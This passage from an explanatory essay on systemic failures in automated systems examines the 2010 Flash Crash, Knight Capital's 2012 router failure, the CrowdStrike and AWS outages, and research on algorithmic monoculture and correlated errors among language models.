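According to the SEC, Procter & Gamble's shares fell about 37 percent and 3M's about 21 percent, and more than a quarter of exchange-traded funds briefly lost over half their value. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

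### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. The best evidence about them comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title. Their records identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering over 15,000 accounts. They classified accounts using only the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded actively on those days but never held a large position for long. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

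They then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices from second to second. The relationship was much the same for High Frequency Traders while prices collapsed as on the three earlier days, but it changed for ordinary Market Makers. High Frequency Traders also tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, on calm days as well as on 6 May. Their share of trading was about 34 percent on the earlier days and about 29 percent on 6 May.

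The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days. Waddell & Reed's order was more than twelve times as large. During the fall, investors selling to reduce their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who meant to keep them. A mixed group that Kirilenko and colleagues called Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. They were probably selling shares against the E-minis they bought.

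These findings indicate that the fast traders' programs didn't malfunction or switch to an unusual strategy, but the traders may still have caused harm. Keeping holdings small is prudent for a firm, and it works as long as someone else is ready to take the contracts. When every intermediary does this while facing a very large seller, they pass the selling on instead of absorbing it.

The study covers only the E-mini, and its data include only completed trades, so it could not show who cancelled offers to buy. It found no statistically significant change in the fast traders' pattern, which does not establish that nothing changed. Even if these traders would have done the same on another day, their selling of about 2,000 contracts just before the pause coincided with large further price falls.

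### Was the big order the cause?

The staff attributed the crash to a nervous, thin market combined with one large sale carried out with no limit on price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up their report in *Crash Cart* (2010) by saying "there was no one culprit."

CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) that the order made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and under 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but it's fair to ask how such a small share of trading could move prices so far.

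Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that share of volume is the wrong measure of an order's size. In their theory, trading runs faster in a more active market, and the typical large order is a smaller share of the day's volume. That share falls in inverse proportion to the market's activity raised to the power of two thirds, so in a market 1,000 times as active as another, an order one hundredth the size relative to volume is just as unusual. On this scale the Waddell & Reed order was an extreme outlier, as were the sales behind the crashes of 1929 and 1987. They add that selling quickly makes the temporary fall in price larger. This is a reasonable answer to the exchange, but it assumes that a theory that fits ordinary orders also holds for very rare ones.

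Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained the seller's trading records, found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price. This contradicts another objection, from the market data company Nanex, that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, and so may not have been pushing the price down.

Aldrich and colleagues also support the staff's explanation. They simulated a market with two fast traders and one trader representing everyone else, and found that a large sale could cause a crash without any news. The chance of a crash depended on the balance between fast traders and slower investors. A model with three traders can show that the explanation is possible, but not that it is correct. They note that nobody can rerun the afternoon or inspect the other firms' programs.

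### The break between markets

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) emphasize the breakdown of arbitrage. They estimate that the link between the prices of the E-mini and SPY broke at about 2:44:27 and returned at about 2:53:33. During that time, a large seller had to rely on the buyers in one market, whereas arbitrageurs would normally have brought in buyers from the others. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen reported that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Yueshen estimated that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling into the disconnected market.

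The steep fall began at 2:41 or 2:42, at least two minutes before the link broke, so the break didn't start it. But the break could well have made the last minute before the pause worse and slowed the recovery afterwards. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

It is also unclear why the link broke. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that arbitrageurs ran into risk limits. When the price moves up and down, an arbitrageur's purchases and sales roughly cancel out. But in a long one-way fall, the arbitrageur keeps buying E-minis and selling SPY until it reaches the largest position allowed by its clearing firm, which guarantees its trades. If this is right, limits that protected each firm from ruin helped to break the link between the markets.

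### Toxic order flow

The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that market makers had good reason to leave. Market makers lose money when they trade with someone who knows more about where prices are heading, and the economists call orders "toxic" when this is likely. Their measure of toxicity, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the estimated gap between buying and selling in each block. They found that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash and proposed it as an early warning.

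In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko rejected the claim that VPIN gave warning of the crash. They found that the measure peaked after the crash, that it predicted volatility poorly, and that most of its apparent success came from a mechanical link to trading volume. Heavy trading tends to go with volatile prices, so any measure that rises with volume will seem to give some warning.

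The critique seriously weakens the case for using VPIN as a warning signal. It does less damage to the idea behind VPIN, because market makers may still have feared that sellers were better informed. That fear would explain why buyers left, and it would be consistent with the staff's account of what happened next.

### The spoofing case

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one plans to cancel. Sarao's program posted large offers to sell E-minis a few steps above the current price and moved them as the price moved, so that they were visible but rarely filled. Other traders would see heavy selling interest and might lower their prices.

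Sarao's program ran for over two hours on 6 May. The CFTC (2016) put its orders at between $170 million and over $200 million, or 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, put Sarao's profit that day at $879,018. In the CFTC's settlement (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

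Sarao's spoofing was illegal, but there are good reasons to think it contributed little to the crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues found the order book similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, none of which ended in a crash. They also used 34 days of trading to estimate how much prices respond to sell orders placed where Sarao put his. An extra 2,400 contracts, his typical amount, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds, compared with a fall of around 500 basis points in the crash.

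The estimate comes mostly from ordinary days, so the effect may have been larger when traders were already frightened. Two hours of false offers may also have driven some buyers away before 2:40, which Aldrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out. The authorities alleged only that Sarao "contributed" to the imbalance. A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* objected that everyone who trades contributes to one side of the order book or the other.

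The staff's explanation therefore remains the best supported, and the break in arbitrage is a likely reason the last minute was so severe. If Waddell & Reed had set a minimum price or a maximum selling speed, there would probably have been no crash that afternoon. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, this makes the crash partly an accident with an obvious remedy. But the firm's program did so much damage only because many other firms had independently chosen to hold small positions and leave the market quickly, and changing any one firm's behavior would have made hardly any difference.

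### The recovery

A speaker at a Senate hearing two weeks after the crash, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. The market recovered nearly all of it within half an hour. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices that differed by 60 percent or more from those at 2:40 p.m.

An investor whose stop order sold a share at half its value got no refund, because the cancellations covered only the most extreme trades. The buyer gained what that investor lost, so much of the harm was a transfer of money between traders. The chairman of the SEC said that the crash had also undermined confidence in the market, which benefited no one.

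The market recovered quickly because the companies were as valuable at 3:00 as they had been at 2:30, so anyone who noticed the low prices had a reason to buy. In addition, the program ran out of contracts to sell, the firms that had paused could return, and no large institution failed in the meantime. The crash also ended almost an hour before the 4 p.m. close. Investment funds and lenders use closing prices to value what people own and to decide when to demand more collateral from borrowers. If prices had been near their lowest at the close, some of those demands might have forced further sales, the kind of feedback that Gai and Kapadia found makes contagion more likely.

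Other large markets have since had similar episodes. Prices of US government bonds shot up and fell back on 15 October 2014, and the British pound dropped sharply against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016 before regaining much of the loss. These recoveries are reassuring about sudden price falls when investors can still judge what an asset is worth, but less so about automated actions that nobody can cancel the same evening.

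## How did one faulty order router lose 460 million dollars?

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made four million stock trades by mistake, and the exchanges let most of them stand. One firm's program caused this loss, whereas the flash crash involved thousands of traders reacting to one another. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the agency's case against the firm.

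### The fault

Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares, for itself and its customers. One of its main programs for sending orders to exchanges was a router called SMARS. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, and one exchange had 300 on offer and another had 700, SMARS would fill the customer's order, called the parent order, by sending a child order to each exchange. It had to keep a running count of the shares bought so that it would stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

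Until 2003 Knight used a function in SMARS called Power Peg, which kept such a count. The firm then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step earlier in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to stop, and nobody retested it. The fault had no effect for seven years because nobody used the function.

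In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for orders from ordinary investors, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Each eligible order carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code the router ran. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe as long as the new code replaced the old on every server.

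SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., while Knight was processing orders for pre-market trading. An internal system began sending automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

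After the market opened, flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which sent out child orders rapidly without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it had no link to pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff soon saw large positions building up. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a failing system from the market, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. INSEAD Knowledge reports that officials on the exchange's trading floor also noticed the unusual trades and warned the firm.

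In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The new code was working correctly, though undoing a recent change is a sensible thing to try when a system fails. Without the new code, the flag activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so a fault on one server became a common-mode failure of all eight. The order doesn't give the time of this repair, so we can't tell how much of the loss came afterwards.

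In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It made nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks (a long position). In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy (a short position).

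Knight's loss became final when it closed these positions. Its own trading had probably moved prices against it, raising those of the shares it now had to sell and lowering those of the shares it had to buy back. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times*. It later reported $461.1 million including related costs (*Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, 2012), which is why two figures are in circulation.

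Knight Capital Group's annual report (*Form 10-K*) shows pre-tax earnings of $187 million for 2011, so the loss equaled about two and a half years of profit at that rate. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) said that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it and that the resulting cash shortage threatened its survival. Within a week, a group of investors supplied $400 million. In return they received stock convertible into 73 percent of the company, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight merged with Getco, one of the investors, in July 2013.

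### The market access rule

A broker has market access when it can send orders directly to an exchange. Before 2010 some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without checking the orders first, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The SEC ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010.

The rule requires brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. These must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must control these safeguards itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year. The rule remains in force, and it also covers crypto assets that count as securities, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

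*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, explains why the controls had to apply before orders reached the market. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, Knight's faulty router ran for more than 40 minutes.

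According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule covers every order, whether a trader enters it by hand or a computer generates it. The SEC staff let each broker choose its own dollar limits, but said the broker should be able to show how those limits meaningfully restrict its exposure.

### The missing controls

Most of Knight's checks for errors came before orders reached the router. The 212 customer orders were valid, so they passed those checks. The error arose at the last step, when the router turned single orders into many, and Knight had no control there that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a comparison would have shown the mismatch almost at once.

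One check did apply to child orders. It stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5 percent above the best price in the market when the parent order arrived, or selling at more than 9.5 percent below it. But it didn't cover orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders.

The unwanted trades collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the account ended the morning with positions more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm also had no automatic cutoff on trading based on its total exposure. It relied on staff watching a monitoring program called PMON, which displayed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The 33 Account also held positions from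 several other sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

An automatic limit on Knight's positions might have prevented most of the loss. The final positions, long and short together, totaled about $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within a second. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, but even a $500 million limit would have stopped the router in under three and a half minutes. The loss would then have been about $35 million, if it had stayed in proportion to the positions. The actual pace was surely uneven and may have been slower before the failed repair, so these times are rough.

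Knight already had the necessary technology, since a footnote in the order says that one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit or loss. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists similar controls that might have contained the loss, including a cap on the number of orders in a given period and a "kill switch". According to the paper, one reason firms go without such controls is that every check delays an order slightly. Most of the trading firms interviewed for it that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time.

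### Earlier warnings

When the market access rule took effect in 2011, Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls and concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

The firm had another opportunity that October. On the Monday after a weekend disaster recovery exercise, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate real price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs to that system, but none would have affected a fault in another. The SEC found that Knight had reacted to such events narrowly, with changes "designed to prevent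 the exact problem at hand from recurring."

The Chicago Fed's interviews suggest that other firms had similar problems. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms interviewed, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had every exchange. One firm added new checks after its first incident, then had a second when somebody fixing the faulty code introduced another bug. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes, which is a good reason not to rely on preventing each one. They conducted just over 30 interviews across several kinds of organisation, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

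### How far to trust the SEC's account

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw argued that nobody should read the order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules required. The order therefore lists what Knight's staff failed to do, but contains little about why their choices made sense to them at the time. American aviation has a separate body that investigates accidents, but electronic trading has none. Allspaw also warned that a large loss makes the decisions before it look worse, and asked whether we would think Knight just as careless if it had lost $1,000.

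This is a strong objection to some of the SEC's findings. The 97 e-mails look like an obvious warning now, but we don't know how many other automatic messages the staff received on an ordinary morning. Even the failed repair may have been a good decision given what the technicians could see.

The objection is weaker against the finding about limits, because the SEC had described the danger and required the safeguard before the accident. An automatic limit also doesn't require anyone to notice a warning or diagnose a fault under pressure. We can therefore be fairly confident that a limit would have reduced the loss, even though the SEC's order leaves much of the staff's behaviour unexplained.

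### Skill and authority

SMARS had the same capabilities and authority on 1 August as on 31 July. It could split up an order and send out the pieces, and it could buy and sell on the firm's account with no enforced limit on the total. The eighth server had held the same defective code for seven years. Only the flag on the incoming orders was new, and it triggered the failure that day. The loss could become so large because the router's link to the market had no cap.

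The router's average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade a minute, would have lost about $5,000 in 45 minutes. SMARS was individually weak but caused great harm because it traded so fast, and the harm began with only one faulty copy.

Evaluating what the router could do would have given no warning, because the fault was an inability to count. More skill might have helped, since a program that could recognise a completed order would have stopped. The same code would also have been harmless if it had been connected to a simulated exchange. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013). Those questions apply equally to simple and sophisticated components.

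### One firm's accident

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, apply Perrow's theory to automated markets and treat Knight as a failure of one firm, unlike the market-wide crash of 2010. The accident did begin much like Three Mile Island. The leftover code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, and nobody anticipated how they would combine. But Perrow was mainly interested in accidents that defeat the safeguards, and Knight lacked the most important one.

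Knight's trades also affected other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

There was no market-wide collapse. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012) that safeguards introduced after the flash crash had helped, including automatic pauses in individual stocks whose prices moved sharply. The SEC had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. It probably also helped that Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced, leaving it about $350 million long overall, whereas Waddell & Reed's program in 2010 had only sold.

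The exchanges also had clearer rules about which trades to cancel. The Trade, an industry magazine, reported that the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Schapiro later defended letting the others stand, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, arguing that Knight should bear the cost of its mistake. Much of the $460 million therefore went to the traders on the other side, and Knight's shareholders lost about 70 percent of their equity.

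## What happens when everyone depends on the same software or model?

Knight's faulty router mostly hurt Knight, because no other firm ran it. When thousands of organisations run the same program, a single mistake by its supplier can stop all of them at once, however careful each one is. Two large suppliers have published detailed accounts of such failures. Researchers have begun to ask whether decisions can fail in a similar way when many organisations rely on the same AI model, or on different models that make the same mistakes.

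### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each customer's machine, works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it start before other programs and see what they do. But because the sensor runs in the kernel, the whole machine crashes if it tries to read memory it has no access to, whereas Windows would close only the program at fault if an ordinary program did the same.

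CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the sensor, and between releases it sends out small files of patterns that the sensor compares with activity on the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, not code. They let the company respond to a new kind of attack without changing the sensor.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In all the tests, and in the first few files sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The program that checked each file before release was also written to expect 21 values, so it approved the files.

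CrowdStrike released an update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update included a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. Sensors that received the file tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which made them read memory past the end of the list and crash the machine. Like the old code in Knight's router, the defect had no effect until an unusual input reached it.

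Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimates the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. The average loss ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports the same estimate and adds that the outage disrupted a quarter of these companies, including every airline among them.

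Parametrix's estimate is rough because it comes from a model and was published only five days after the outage. The total was probably higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and other countries. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

This was a common-mode failure in which identical programs received the same input. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. It now sends new files to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, waiting at each step to check for problems. If the first group had been 1 percent of the affected machines, the defect would have crashed about 85,000 machines. Customers can also now choose when and where to install these files. Both changes mean that some machines wait longer for the protection against new attacks that the files provide.

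### The Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and databases to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes step by step how two copies of a simple program interfered with each other in its October 2025 outage.

AWS divides its data centres into regions. DynamoDB, one of its databases, runs on a large and changing set of machines in each region. Other computers find it through DNS, the system that turns names into numerical addresses. AWS automated updates to these addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines each name should point to. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations, so the others can continue if one fails.

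Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region was running unusually slowly. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan to every address and began deleting old plans. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and, because its check was out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the service. This also left all the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so staff had to repair the system by hand.

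The fault needed two Enactors, so a test of one would not have revealed it. The accident fits Perrow's warning that safeguards add parts and so create new kinds of failure. It isn't a good argument for running a single Enactor, though, because updates would stop whenever that copy failed.

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS had restored them by 2:25 a.m. But the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 p.m., because the first failure had caused others. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check each one every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and these checks depend on DynamoDB. Many leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, adding to the work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually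 got the system working again by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines.

This left a backlog of network settings for newly started computers. Automatic health checks then failed on equipment that was working properly, so the software repeatedly took it out of service and put it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of this safeguard, which returned the working equipment to service.

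After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. The same kind of automation ran in other regions, but the failure stayed mostly in Virginia because each region has its own plans and the delay that night was local. Some effects did spread through hidden dependencies. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not log in to Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because its software relied on a service in Virginia.

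The two outages suggest that sharing a program matters less than sharing whatever triggers the fault. CrowdStrike sent the same damaging file to customers everywhere, whereas AWS's regions had the same defect but not the unlucky timing that triggered it.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages the following year raised the question of whether separate failures had a common cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that Microsoft's e-mail and office services failed on 11 November. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures the next day.

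The government and the companies said that there was no evidence linking the outages to each other or to a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. Several of the organisations had an interest in playing down the events, but the causes they gave differ enough to make coincidence plausible.

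The outages may be connected more weakly, through pressure to install security fixes quickly. AI tools have been finding flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, and organisations are hurrying to fix them before attackers exploit them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after such fixes. The NSA said only that the outage had happened during routine maintenance. Nobody has shown that the same pressure explains the other outages.

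The FAA's failure had almost the opposite cause to CrowdStrike's. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, devices that direct network traffic. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that a newly installed router in Arkansas sent out thousands of connection attempts and overloaded older parts of the system. Controllers had intermittent faults on both their main and backup lines. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

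L3Harris said it had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. The equipment maker HPE said the device it had supplied "did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). If both are right, the fault lay in how the equipment worked together. Using different products protects an organisation against a defect in one of them, but it also creates more connections that can go wrong.

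### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

In all of these cases something broke, but dependence on one system can do harm even when it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. They proved that the group's decisions can get worse when everyone switches to one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any member would be alone.

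A hiring example, simpler than their model, shows why. Two firms each have one job to fill, and the same three people apply to both. One applicant is outstanding and would be worth an extra $100,000 to whichever firm hired them, while the other two would be worth nothing extra. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. Each can use its own reviewer, who ranks the outstanding applicant first 80 percent of the time, or an algorithm that does so 90 percent of the time. When either makes a mistake, it ranks that applicant last.

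If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so both miss the outstanding applicant whenever it is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time. If they use separate reviewers whose mistakes are independent, both miss the applicant only when both reviewers are wrong, which is 4 percent of the time.

| | Chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding applicant | Average gain per firm |
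|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 96% | $48,000 each |
| One uses the algorithm, one its reviewer | 98% | $54,000 with the algorithm, $44,000 with the reviewer |
| Both use the algorithm | 90% | $45,000 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses a reviewer, switching to the algorithm raises its gain from $48,000 to $54,000, and if its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from $44,000 to $45,000. So both firms switch, and each gains $45,000 instead of the $48,000 it would have gained if both had kept using reviewers.

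The example depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If they had gone to the same schools and shared the same prejudices, they would often miss the same people, and the more accurate algorithm could easily be the better choice for everyone. The result also shows only that harm is possible, not how likely or large it would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in one type of hiring market, the total value when firms choose selfishly is at least half of the best possible. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves other models of monoculture open. A loss of up to half would still be large, and a limit on the total loss doesn't show who bears it.

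In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) worried that employers using systems built from the same data or models may all reject the same people. Someone rejected by mistake at one firm can usually apply to another, but that helps little if the other firm's system makes the same mistake.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

An employer might avoid monoculture by choosing a different AI company from its rivals. Whether this works depends on how different the companies' models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same answer.

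In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched one third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers to each question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who used both would have gained almost no variety.

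Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3 percent would have got none. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because all the firms were hiring for the same job and even good, independent recruiters would have turned down many of the same unsuitable people.

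Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found even closer agreement in forecasting. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the probability of events in 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The models may have seen some of the outcomes during training, but removing the questions where this looked likely made almost no difference.

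The way Spiro measured errors makes some correlation unavoidable. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, not from these questions.

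Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' mistakes. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the website's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for this, the models had no detectable influence. The study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The website's users were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to copy them, which may not be true of people elsewhere.

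### How much of the agreement is surprising?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that judging whether models agree "too much" requires first deciding how much agreement to expect, and that this decision can determine the result. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theory and Garg co-wrote the study of correlated errors, so they are partly criticizing their own field.

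Suppose two models each answer 75 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and all the questions equally hard, they would both be wrong on about six. But if 25 of the questions are too hard for either model, both will be wrong on all 25, even if they have nothing else in common.

Jo and colleagues analysed the same kind of data with a method from educational testing that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each model is. They treated each possible answer as a separate item, so the method could also account for wrong answers that are especially likely to be chosen. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

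However, the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, any question they all got wrong looked hard, and the models appeared unrelated. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The more alike the models in a sample are, the harder it is to detect their similarity. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They couldn't determine whether there was little monoculture in the first dataset or the dataset had too little variety to reveal it.

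A hospital that uses one model to check another gets little protection if both fail on the same cases, whether because they share training data or because the cases are hard. The cause matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. If the models share training data, the hospital has reason to look for one trained differently. If the cases are hard, another model may not help, and the hospital might need more information or a specialist. Knight and Leveson suspected difficulty when their separately written programs, which had no shared training data, failed together.

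### Training models to fail differently

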